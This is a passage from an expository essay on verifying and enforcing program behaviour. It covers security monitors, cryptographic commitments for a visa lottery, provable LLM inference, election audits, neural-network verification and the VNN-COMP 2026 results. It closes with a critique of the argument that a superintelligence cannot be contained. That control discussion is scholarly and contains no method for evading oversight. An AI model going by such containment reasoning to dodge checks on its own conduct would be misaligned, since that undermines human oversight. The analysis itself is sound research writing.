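Secrecy is difficult for another reason. To tell whether a report depends on the driver's penalty points, a monitor would have to compare it with the report the program would have produced for different points, but it observes only one run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example that a program may not send any messages after it has read a file. The monitor then needs to record only whether the program has read one. This rule stops the program from sending the file's contents, but it also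 blocks many harmless messages.

Six years later Kevin Hamlen, Greg Morrisett and Schneider compared three ways of enforcing a rule in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006):

- **Static analysis** accepts or rejects a program before it runs. It can enforce exactly the decidable properties.
- **Monitoring** intervenes during the run.
- **Rewriting** changes the program beforehand so that it can't break the rule, while preserving the behaviour of programs that already obey it.

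They also corrected the earlier account of monitors, which had counted as enforceable some rules that no monitor can enforce. One example is a rule against sending anyone the text of a program that eventually stops. Each violation happens at a definite moment, and simulating the program would eventually confirm it. But a monitor has to decide before the message goes out, and if the program runs for ever, the monitor may hold back a permitted message for ever.

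Rewriting can enforce some rules that neither of the other methods can. To keep the penalty points out of the service report, a rewriter could replace every look-up of the points with the number zero. The new report can't depend on the points, and if the original didn't either, the report is unchanged. The rewriter doesn't need to determine which controllers leak the points. In his dissertation, Hamlen built a rewriter for Microsoft's .NET platform that also supplies a proof that the rewritten code obeys the rule.

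Some monitors can insert and suppress a program's actions as well as stop it. According to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), a paper on the computers that run industrial machinery, such monitors can also enforce some "eventually" properties. If the engine controller ignored the mechanic's request, the monitor could send its own reply, such as "no data available". That would satisfy the rule, but the mechanic still wouldn't have the data.

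A monitor also enforces its rule when the rule is a bad one. It will keep the filter on even if the filter is about to catch fire, unless someone wrote that exception into the rule.

### What must a gatekeeper let in?

Blocking or rewriting leaves open which programs to admit in the first place. Since no checkable rulebook covers exactly the programs that obey a rule like the filter rule, Pérez-Acle asks what a gatekeeper needs in practice. Let *P* be all the programs that obey the rule, and *O* those that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set *A* that contains everything in *O* and nothing outside *P*:

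*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

His admission theorem states that a gatekeeper who always reaches a verdict can meet both demands if and only if some such *A* is decidable. If the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some applicants, a confirmable *A* is enough.

The proof has two directions. If a gatekeeper succeeds, the programs it admits form a suitable *A*, and its procedure decides or confirms membership of *A*. Conversely, any such procedure for a suitable *A* can serve as the gatekeeper.

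For example, a regulator could publish one controller proved to comply and promise to admit any copy that changes only the table of fuel settings, provided the proof covers every possible table. It can recognise such a copy by comparing the program texts. It may admit or refuse any other compliant controller, so it doesn't have to decide the hard cases. The eBPF verifier in Linux uses a decidable set *A*. Proof-carrying code uses a confirmable one, the set of all programs for which a valid proof exists.

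A simple *A* can exclude many good programs. Pérez-Acle examined every machine with three, four or five states in a simple model. A list of machines containing no forbidden operation covered 71.9 per cent of the compliant three-state machines but only 47.3 per cent of the compliant five-state ones. For secrecy, the coverage of a list of machines that published nothing fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent.

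If the law requires the regulator to approve every compliant controller, then *O* equals *P* and the task is impossible again. A legislature can avoid this by writing down which controllers have a right to approval, instead of giving that right to every controller that obeys the rule.

### A lottery that nobody can rerun

Each year the US State Department runs a lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas. It puts applicants from each region in random order and takes the required number from the top. Some applicants suspect that the draw favours people the government likes. This suspicion can endanger winners, who may face reprisals at home from people who think they won by collaborating with American agencies.

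Publishing the source code wouldn't settle the matter, as the debate about transparency has shown. Kroll and colleagues add that the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could reproduce a draw. The department also can't publish the applications, because they are private. Kroll and colleagues propose a redesign that relies on two cryptographic tools.

The first is a *commitment*, which binds the department to a file without revealing it. The department adds a long random key to the file, runs both through a function that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from the string. The department can later reveal the file and the key, and anyone can recompute the string to check that it matches. Finding a different file and key that produce the same string is also infeasible, so the department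 can't swap the file after publishing the string.

The department can still commit to a meaningless file or refuse to reveal the file later. A court could punish either, but it would prefer to know sooner. The second tool, a *zero-knowledge proof*, lets the department prove a fact about a committed file without revealing the file.

In a classic construction, a mapmaker has coloured a map in three colours so that neighbouring countries always differ, and wants to prove this without revealing the colouring.

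1. She swaps the three colours round at random, for example by making everything red blue, and commits separately to the colour of each country.
2. A sceptic chooses one border.
3. She opens the commitments for the two countries on either side, and the sceptic checks that their colours differ.
4. They repeat this many times, with a new random swap each time.

If she has no valid colouring, at least one border will fail the check in each round. On a map with 100 borders, the sceptic has at least a 1 per cent chance of choosing such a border each time, so her chance of going undetected for 2,000 rounds is at most about two in a billion. If she is honest, the sceptic sees only two different colours chosen at random in each round and learns nothing about the original colouring.

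Computer scientists can translate any question in NP into a map like this one. One such question is whether some file both matches a published commitment and makes a certain program produce a certain result. Modern systems use much faster methods, and many produce a single proof file that anyone can check without asking questions.

With these tools, the lottery could work as follows:

1. Long before applications open, the department publishes a commitment to its software and another to a secret random number.
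2. When applications close, it commits to the full list of applications.
3. A public ceremony produces a second random number. Combining it with the first gives a *seed*, from which the software calculates every random choice in the draw.
4. The department announces the winners, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications and the seed, selected them.

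Rerunning the draw would now give the same winners every time. The list of applications must be final before the ceremony, because an official who knew the seed could otherwise rearrange the list until a favoured applicant won. Each applicant could also supply a number on the application form to help generate the seed, which would then be unpredictable as long as at least one of those numbers was.

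The ceremony for making a random draw needs care, because the draw can be biased or rigged. In 1969 the US government drew birthdays to decide which men to draft into the military, and men born late in the year were too likely to be called up. A lottery official in Iowa was convicted after installing software that let him predict the winning numbers.

The proof shows that the department applied the rule it had committed to, a property Kroll and colleagues call *procedural regularity*. It doesn't show that the rule is fair, or even that it is the rule in the statute. In the lottery for 2012, programming errors produced incorrect results, and a zero-knowledge proof would still have confirmed that the department had run the faulty program faithfully. Kroll and colleagues therefore also want an oversight body to compare the code with the law.

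The list of applications could also contain invented people. If one of them won, an official could give the visa to somebody else. Kroll and colleagues say this is harder to prevent, and refer to methods from secure voting.

### Proving which model answered

A customer of an AI company has a problem similar to the visa applicant's, because the company may advertise one model and quietly use a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes that the company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model.

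Producing such a proof takes a lot of computation and memory, mainly because it has to account for every intermediate number the model computes, but also because the arithmetic uses a type of whole number that AI chips weren't designed for. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving one small training step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one processor only because the prover handles the layers one at a time. Matrix products are comparatively easy to prove with random challenges, much as in Freivalds' method. For other operations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

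The cost has fallen quickly. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

| System | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Size of the proof | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | about 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | about 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | about 19 MB | Yes |

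Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that his system is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM for each weight and token, though the systems ran on different hardware, so the times aren't strictly comparable. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and add about 6.4 cents to a request of 4,096 tokens. Anthropic's FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as long as running the model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. For training, Xia and colleagues report that proving a step takes about a thousand times as much computation as the step itself.

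These figures come with restrictions. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal the whole model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation of the text so far. It doesn't check the random choices models usually make when generating text, and a reply that the company has cut short still passes.

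Both systems prove statements about a modified model. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, and the results can vary slightly with the hardware, so there isn't one exact answer to prove. Solberg replaced this with exact whole-number arithmetic. His version's most likely next token matches the original model's in 86.3 per cent of cases, but his versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. For the proof to apply to what customers received, a company would have to serve them the modified model.

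Some checks take less computation. A company can run the model on a chip that certifies which software it is running, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker. Several companies can also run the same model and compare results, which requires at least one of them to be honest.

A valid proof shows that a particular model produced the answer. It doesn't show that the answer is correct, so bad medical advice from that model can also have a valid proof.

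### Elections without trusting the software

Voting machines are hard to check by any method that examines software. A federal commission has the machines tested and certified, but Kroll and colleagues report that election officials have often used uncertified updated versions. The ballot is also secret, so voters can't simply look up how the machine recorded their votes.

In 2006 Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of NIST proposed that voting systems be *software-independent*, meaning that an unnoticed fault in the software can't change an election's outcome without leaving some way to detect the change. A touch-screen machine that keeps only electronic records isn't software-independent, because a faulty program can corrupt the votes and the records together. A scanner that counts paper ballots is, because people can recount the ballots by hand. Some cryptographic systems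 also qualify, because they let voters check that the count includes their votes.

The US Election Assistance Commission made software independence a requirement in version 2.0 of its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, adopted in 2021. States can choose whether to follow the guidelines.

Paper ballots are useful only if somebody checks them. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they don't find it, they count all the ballots by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that a wrong outcome will pass the audit. Colorado carried out the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

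Suppose the machines report that Ann beat Bob by 55 per cent to 45, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. One standard method works like this:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. Multiply the score by 1.1 (which is 0.55/0.5) if it is for Ann, and by 0.9 (0.45/0.5) if it is for Bob.
3. Stop and confirm the result if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. Otherwise, draw another ballot.
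4. If the score still hasn't reached 20 when the officials run out of patience, count every ballot by hand.

After 600 ballots, 330 for Ann and 270 for Bob, the score is about 20.2 and the audit ends. If the sample had split evenly, the score would be about 0.05.

To see why the risk is at most 5 per cent, suppose Ann and Bob really tied. Each ballot is then equally likely to raise or lower the score by a tenth, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 in such a game has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If Bob really won, the game is worse than fair and the chance is smaller.

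When the reported result is correct, this audit needs about 600 ballots on average, whether 100,000 people voted or 10 million. A narrower margin requires many more ballots, about 60,000 if Ann's reported lead is 1 percentage point instead of 10.

Officials need to check far fewer ballots if the machine keeps a separate record of each ballot that they can match to the paper. Misreading one ballot changes the gap between the candidates by at most two votes. A machine that turned a defeat or a tie into a lead of 10 percentage points must therefore have misread at least 5 per cent of the ballots. In that case, the chance that 59 randomly chosen ballots all match their records is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. The rule of three gives nearly the same sample size, since 3/0.05 is 60. With a lead of 1 point, about 600 matching ballots are enough.

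This makes random testing much more powerful than it was for flight software. An auditor only has to rule out errors large enough to change the winner, and can sample the ballots cast in the election itself, so the test cases come from real use. The auditor doesn't need to know why the machine misread a ballot, or whether its programmer intended it to.

The audit works only if the paper ballots are right. Officials have to store the ballots securely and account for all of them. Where voters choose on a screen and a machine prints the ballot, the voters also have to notice if it prints the wrong name. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested this in a mock election in which every printed ballot contained an error. Without prompting, only 40 per cent of the voters looked over their ballots, and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. An audit of misprinted ballots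 could confirm the wrong winner. Voters who mark the paper by hand avoid this problem, though they can still make their own mistakes.

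## How far can neural networks be verified?

A company can prove which model answered a question, but that doesn't show how the model would answer the next one. Finding out in advance requires verifying the neural network itself. In some ways networks are easy programs to analyse. Many contain no loops, so they always finish, and they do little except multiply, add and compare numbers. But the numbers come from training, and there may be billions of them, so people learn almost nothing by reading them.

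A network consists of *neurons* arranged in layers. A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Engineers call this last step ReLU, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compares two small networks with the same layout. The first computes

ReLU(*x* − *y*) + ReLU(*y*) − ReLU(−*y*),

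which is always the larger of *x* and *y*. The second computes

0.24 ReLU(0.33*x* + 0.2*y*) + 0.84 ReLU(−0.1*x* + 1.13*y*) + 0.97 ReLU(1.03*x* − 1.03*y*) + 0.07.

Few people would guess the network's purpose from its weights. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it seems to return roughly the larger input. Suppose a specification requires the output to be within 0.5 of the larger input whenever both inputs are between 0 and 10. The network passes both tests, but it violates the specification for the inputs 10 and 0, where it returns 10.853.

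### Two cases for every neuron

A ReLU neuron is either on, when it passes on its total unchanged, or off, when it outputs 0. If we fix which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear function. In Bollig's second network, the inputs 10 and 0 turn off only the second neuron, and the output for all inputs that do the same is 1.0783*x* − 0.9511*y* + 0.07. A list of linear inequalities defines the inputs that produce a given on-off pattern. If the rule is linear too, a standard method called linear programming can quickly determine whether any of these inputs breaks it.

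A network with *n* ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons. Verification is therefore decidable, even if the inputs can be any real numbers, because the patterns can be checked one at a time. But a network with 300 neurons can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, which is too many to check this way.

A much faster method that always works probably doesn't exist. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) recounts. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later proved that finding a violation is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP, even if the network has only one layer between its inputs and outputs.

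To see why, take the satisfiability problem with its long list of conditions on switches. A network can represent each switch by an input between 0 and 1, and each condition by one neuron. For "switch 4 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 250 is on", the neuron is

ReLU(1 − *x*₄ − (1 − *x*₁₇) − *x*₂₅₀).

When every input is 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Two more neurons per switch compute ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is positive unless *x* is 0 or 1. Deciding whether all these quantities can be 0 at once is the satisfiability problem again.

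### Proving a bound

Take a network that computes

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1),

and suppose we want to prove that *f*(*x*) is never above 1.5 when *x* is between 0 and 2.

Plain intervals aren't enough. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 2. As in the earlier example of *x* − *x*, the calculation ignores that both parts depend on the same *x*.

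An analyser can instead split the problem at *x* = 1 and write each neuron's output as an expression in *x*. Below 1, the second neuron is off and *f*(*x*) = *x*, which is at most 1. Above 1, both neurons are on and *f*(*x*) = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. So *f*(*x*) never exceeds 1. The analyser needs the expressions as well as the split, because plain intervals would still give a range of 0 to 2 for the upper half.

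Splitting at every neuron would bring back the 2ⁿ cases, so analysers start without splitting. A *zonotope* describes a set of values by expressions that share the same unknowns. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that a zonotope passes exactly through the linear steps of a network, and through any ReLU that is always on or always off for the inputs in question. Other ReLUs need an approximation. In the example, the analyser writes *x* as 1 + *e*, where *e* is between −1 and 1. It replaces ReLU(*e*) with *e*/2 + *u*, where *u* is a new unknown between 0 and 0.5. Then *f*(*x*) becomes 1 + *e*/2 − *u*, which lies between 0 and 1.5, a range just narrow enough for the proof.

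Another method, *bound propagation*, puts a straight line above and below each uncertain ReLU and carries these lines through the network. ReLU(*x* − 1) is at least *a*(*x* − 1) for any slope *a* from 0 to 1, so

*f*(*x*) ≤ *x* − *a*(*x* − 1).

With *a* = 0 this limit reaches 2, with *a* = 0.5 it reaches 1.5, and with *a* = 1 it is always 1. The best tools search for good slopes automatically.

Even the best slopes can fail. Suppose two separate neurons both compute ReLU(*x* − 1), and the network subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but the best straight lines still allow 0.5. Analysers therefore combine bound propagation with splitting, in a method called *branch and bound*:

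1. Search for an input that breaks the rule, and report it if there is one.
2. Calculate bounds on the output. If they satisfy the rule, this case is proved.
3. Otherwise, pick a neuron that could be on or off and treat the two possibilities as separate cases. (Some tools divide the range of an input instead.)
4. Repeat for each case until all of them are proved or time runs out, in which case the answer is "unknown".

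This works best when the inputs can vary only a little, because most neurons then stay on or stay off throughout.

### The 2026 competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools on 3,373 main-track tasks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often about two minutes. The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" scores nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75 per cent likely to be right.

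| Tool | Tasks solved | Share | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |

α,β-CROWN, which uses bound propagation with branch and bound, had also won the year before, when eight teams entered, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck was new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

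The penalty for wrong answers lowers the scores of tools that rely on testing. SobolBox tries many inputs and reports that the property holds if their outputs look safe. On one set of 21 tasks, it was right 19 times and wrong twice, and scored −110 points.

The size of a network turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty:

| What the networks do | Weights | Tasks α,β-CROWN solved |
|---|---|---|
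| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Classify small photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Sort small photographs into 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Classify larger photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

When researchers first tried to verify properties of ACAS Xu, some checks took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve each of the 186 tasks within two minutes. The leading tools also solved all 100 satisfiability problems that the competition had turned into networks, with up to 100 switches each, although the general problem is NP-hard.

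VGG16 was the largest network, and α,β-CROWN proved every property for it, but some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, has *attention* layers, which let each position in the input draw information from the others. Attention multiplies changing quantities together, so straight lines approximate it poorly. The organisers had also left the easy cases out of the transformer benchmark. For the traffic signs, the tools solved 36 tasks, all by finding counterexamples rather than by proving the property.

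A program called ReluSplitter can make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. It rewrites neurons that are always on or always off, so that a verifier has more cases to consider. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 tasks with networks rewritten this way, but NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT 94.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained this way, was right on 57.2 per cent of test images. For 35.5 per cent of all test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 8 steps out of 255. For a similar network with a limit of 2 steps, the figures were 83.5 and 66.0 per cent.

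The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a proof, so they accept a tool's report that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. This matters for the small transformers, where a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties proved, compared with α,β-CROWN's 123. ACT may have proved them all, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a faulty tool that always answered "holds" might also have scored 100 per cent. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. Ladner and colleagues want tools to supply checkable proofs eventually.

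### Rounding

Most of these tools analyse networks as if their arithmetic were exact, but computers round numbers. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the computer can't store the extra 1. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results from the same network.

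Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that proved the property.

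This makes the scoring consistent, but the organisers' own run also involves rounding, so a proof about exact numbers may not hold for the program that people use. Another approach is to verify that program directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of neural-network code in C with known answers, for comparing ordinary program analysers.

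### Language models

The model in Anthropic's FlashProve tests has 401 billion weights, about 2,900 times as many as VGG16. Researchers have begun with much smaller models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates bounds on attention in GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, when particular inputs are changed slightly. The bounds cover only the first two of GPT-2's twelve layers, so they do not bound its final output.

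Text creates another difficulty because it can be any length. Theorists usually study a transformer that takes a text as input and outputs yes or no, and ask whether any text makes it output yes. The result depends on how they simplify the transformer.

In *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues prove that this question is undecidable for transformers with only two attention layers. They assume that texts can be any length and that the precision of the arithmetic grows with the text. Their transformers ignore word order. By averaging over all positions, such a transformer can find each letter's share of the text, and further layers can multiply these shares. It can therefore answer yes exactly when the letter counts solve a given equation. For the equation *a*² = 2*b*² + 1, it would answer yes to a text with three *a*'s and two *b*'s, because 9 = 8 + 1.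 In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of this type, whether it has a whole-number solution. So no algorithm can decide, for every such transformer, whether it ever answers yes.

If the precision is fixed, the question can become decidable. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers in which each position draws on exactly one other position, while the text can still be any length. The question is then EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory exponential in the size of the question. It is this hard because a small transformer can check a very long count. Some transformers of size *n* answer yes only to texts of doubly exponential length, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ letters, which for *n* = 10 is about 10³⁰⁸. This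 result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, unlike the case against quick methods for NP-hard problems.

| Type of network | Length of input | Precision | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network without loops | fixed | exact | decidable, NP-complete |
| Transformer that averages over positions | unlimited | grows with the text | undecidable |
| Transformer that attends to one position at a time | unlimited | fixed | decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |
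| Any transformer that reads a text once | limited | fixed | decidable by trying every text |

Models in use belong in the bottom row because they have a maximum input length and fixed precision. Trying every text is still impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, for example, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of full length.

An undecidable question about neural networks can also have many easy cases. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) studies C-RASP, a small programming language that can express much of what transformers compute. One C-RASP program recognises balanced brackets by counting the opening and closing brackets so far. It rejects the text if closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones or if the totals differ at the end. Whether a C-RASP program accepts any text at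 all is undecidable in general. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless translated such programs into a language for embedded systems and checked them with an existing model checker. For each of their examples, finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total. But they found these programs from sample texts. Nobody has a practical way to extract one from an ordinary trained transformer, so these proofs don't yet apply to language models.

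### From transformers to automata

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a more direct translation. A *weighted automaton* is a machine with finitely many states and a number attached to each step between them. It gives each text a score, such as a probability, by combining the numbers along the paths it could take for that text. Computer scientists already have algorithms for comparing and checking such machines.

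The translation starts from a transformer with one attention layer. First, Agarwal and colleagues show that a simpler network, which reads one token at a time, can compute the attention by keeping two running totals. Then they tabulate this network's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to a chosen length, and compress the table into an automaton. If the table has a simple enough structure, the automaton matches the network exactly for texts up to that length. Otherwise, the error depends on how much the compression loses.

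The barrier is the size of the table. With 50,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of up to two tokens each, it has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Allowing one more token in both the beginnings and the endings multiplies this by 2.5 billion. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues haven't tried the method on a real model. They suspect that any similar method will face the same trade-off, but they haven't proved it. They suggest looking for ways to avoid building the whole table.

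The restriction to one layer also matters. The running totals depend on which token comes last. With one layer, there is only one case to consider for each token in the vocabulary, but in a second layer the totals also depend on all the text before that last token.

### Guarantees from random noise

Statistical methods can handle much larger networks, because they only need to run the network. One is *randomised smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave a rigorous mathematical basis in 2019. To classify a photograph, it adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and takes the most common answer.

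Suppose the network would answer "dog" for a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, with *p* above one half. If somebody alters the photograph slightly, the noisy copies of the new version largely overlap with those of the old one, so "dog" stays in the majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that this holds for every alteration smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share *p* of a bell curve below it. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

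For example, let the colour values run from 0 to 1 and σ be 0.25. If 1,000 noisy copies all give "dog", then by the rule of three, *p* is above 99.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is then about 2.75, and the guarantee covers alterations up to about 0.69. An alteration of that size could change one colour value a lot, but if it were spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values in one of VGG16's photographs, it would change each by less than half of one step out of 255.

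The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the original network. It has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong for a given photograph, although using more copies can reduce that. Adding more noise widens the guarantee but makes the photographs harder to recognise.

Two of the competition's tools, NNV and n2v, can use another statistical method, *conformal inference*. The tool runs the network on randomly drawn inputs and calculates a range that will contain the output for another random input with, say, 99 per cent probability. This method is weaker than randomised smoothing in that it covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, rather than every small alteration, including one that an attacker has chosen.

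### What people can write down

Most properties that people prove about neural networks concern small changes to an input. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), this goes back to a discovery by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that changes too small to see could make even the most accurate image classifiers give a wrong answer. Resistance to such changes is also one of the few requirements for an image classifier that anyone can state exactly. As Bollig points out, if we could write down precisely which pictures show a dog, we probably wouldn't need a neural network to recognise them.

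Broader specifications are possible when the inputs have a clear physical meaning. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and one rule is that it must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Other tasks in the competition are to check whether a controller keeps a drone stable, or whether a predicted setting for a power grid stays within the grid's limits.

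Nobody has a comparable formula for "helpful" or "harmless". A developer could train a second network to recognise harmful text and try to prove that a language model's answers always pass it, but the proof would not rule out harmful text that the second network fails to recognise.

The competition's nearest attempt is a set of 1,080 tasks about chatbots. Some involve people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and others requests for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 weights classifies the list. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting lists. The task is to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

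α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 tasks. In 418 the property held, and in 662 the box contained a point that the network got wrong, although the researchers had trained it to resist such errors. Some of those points may not correspond to any sentence. Equally, a new way of asking the same question may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and no tool verified the language model that produced the numbers.

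## Do the theorems show that AI can never be proved safe?

Nobody can yet prove much about how a large language model will behave. Some researchers argue that nobody will ever prove an advanced AI system safe, because the theorems of Turing and Rice rule it out.

The best-known version of the argument is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no algorithm could reliably keep such a system from harming people. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collect more than forty limits that bear on AI and conclude that nobody can ever prove that AI is 100 per cent safe. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave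 in undecidable ways. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most sweeping claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extending the argument to AI that rewrites its own code.

### The containment argument

The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues goes roughly like this:

1. To contain a superintelligence, a controller must stop it whenever it would harm people and let it act otherwise.
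2. The controller therefore needs a method that takes any program and input and always correctly determines whether running them would harm people.
3. No such method exists. For any program T, somebody could write a program that runs T and then harms people. It is harmful exactly when T stops, so the method would also decide the halting question.
4. A superintelligence can run any program, and its input is the state of the world, which could include any program.
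5. Therefore no controller can contain a superintelligence.

Step 3 is correct, and uses the same reduction that rules out a perfect judge of engine controllers. The first problem is in step 4. An ordinary computer can run any program that fits in its memory, but if its only output is a number on a screen, no program will make it switch off a car's filter. The argument requires a machine that runs whatever program it comes across and then does whatever harm the program calls for. No method can determine, for every input, whether that machine will do harm. But it is easy to show that the machine is unsafe in general, because somebody could give it a program that stops and then harms people. Engineers might still build a different machine and prove that one safe.

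Step 1 also requires more than safety. A controller that keeps the machine switched off prevents all harm, but it fails the test because it also blocks harmless actions. A regulator who must approve every good engine controller has the same impossible task, though the job is much easier if the regulator may refuse some good ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods exist, but they think these can at best make the error rate tiny, not zero. However, a method can be designed so that its errors are false alarms rather than missed harms. Linux's eBPF verifier, for example, rejects every program it can't prove safe, so apart from bugs in the verifier itself, its only mistakes are rejections of safe programs.

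They also dismiss formal verification, because a superintelligence would use a programming language that can express any algorithm. But C can express any algorithm too, and programmers used it for both the Airbus flight-control software and the seL4 kernel. To show how hard the problem is, they point to about 40 five-state Turing machines for which nobody had been able to determine whether they halt. Busy Beaver researchers have since answered that question for all of them, though nobody yet knows whether Antihydra, a six-state machine, halts.

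The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made the main objection within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet people have proved Pythagoras's theorem. It adds that a complex AI may still be very hard to predict in practice.

### Robots that wait for the verdict

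Rice's theorem covers programs that take an input and return an output, whereas a robot keeps sensing and acting for as long as it is switched on. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, prove a version for robots. They use a robot that stands idle while it simulates a Turing machine, a few steps at a time. If the machine stops, the robot starts to behave like one that breaks a given rule. If standing idle would break the rule, they instead use a robot that obeys the rule but freezes if the machine stops. Therefore, no algorithm can determine for every robot, from its program, whether it will always obey traffic laws, for example, or accepted rules of ethics.

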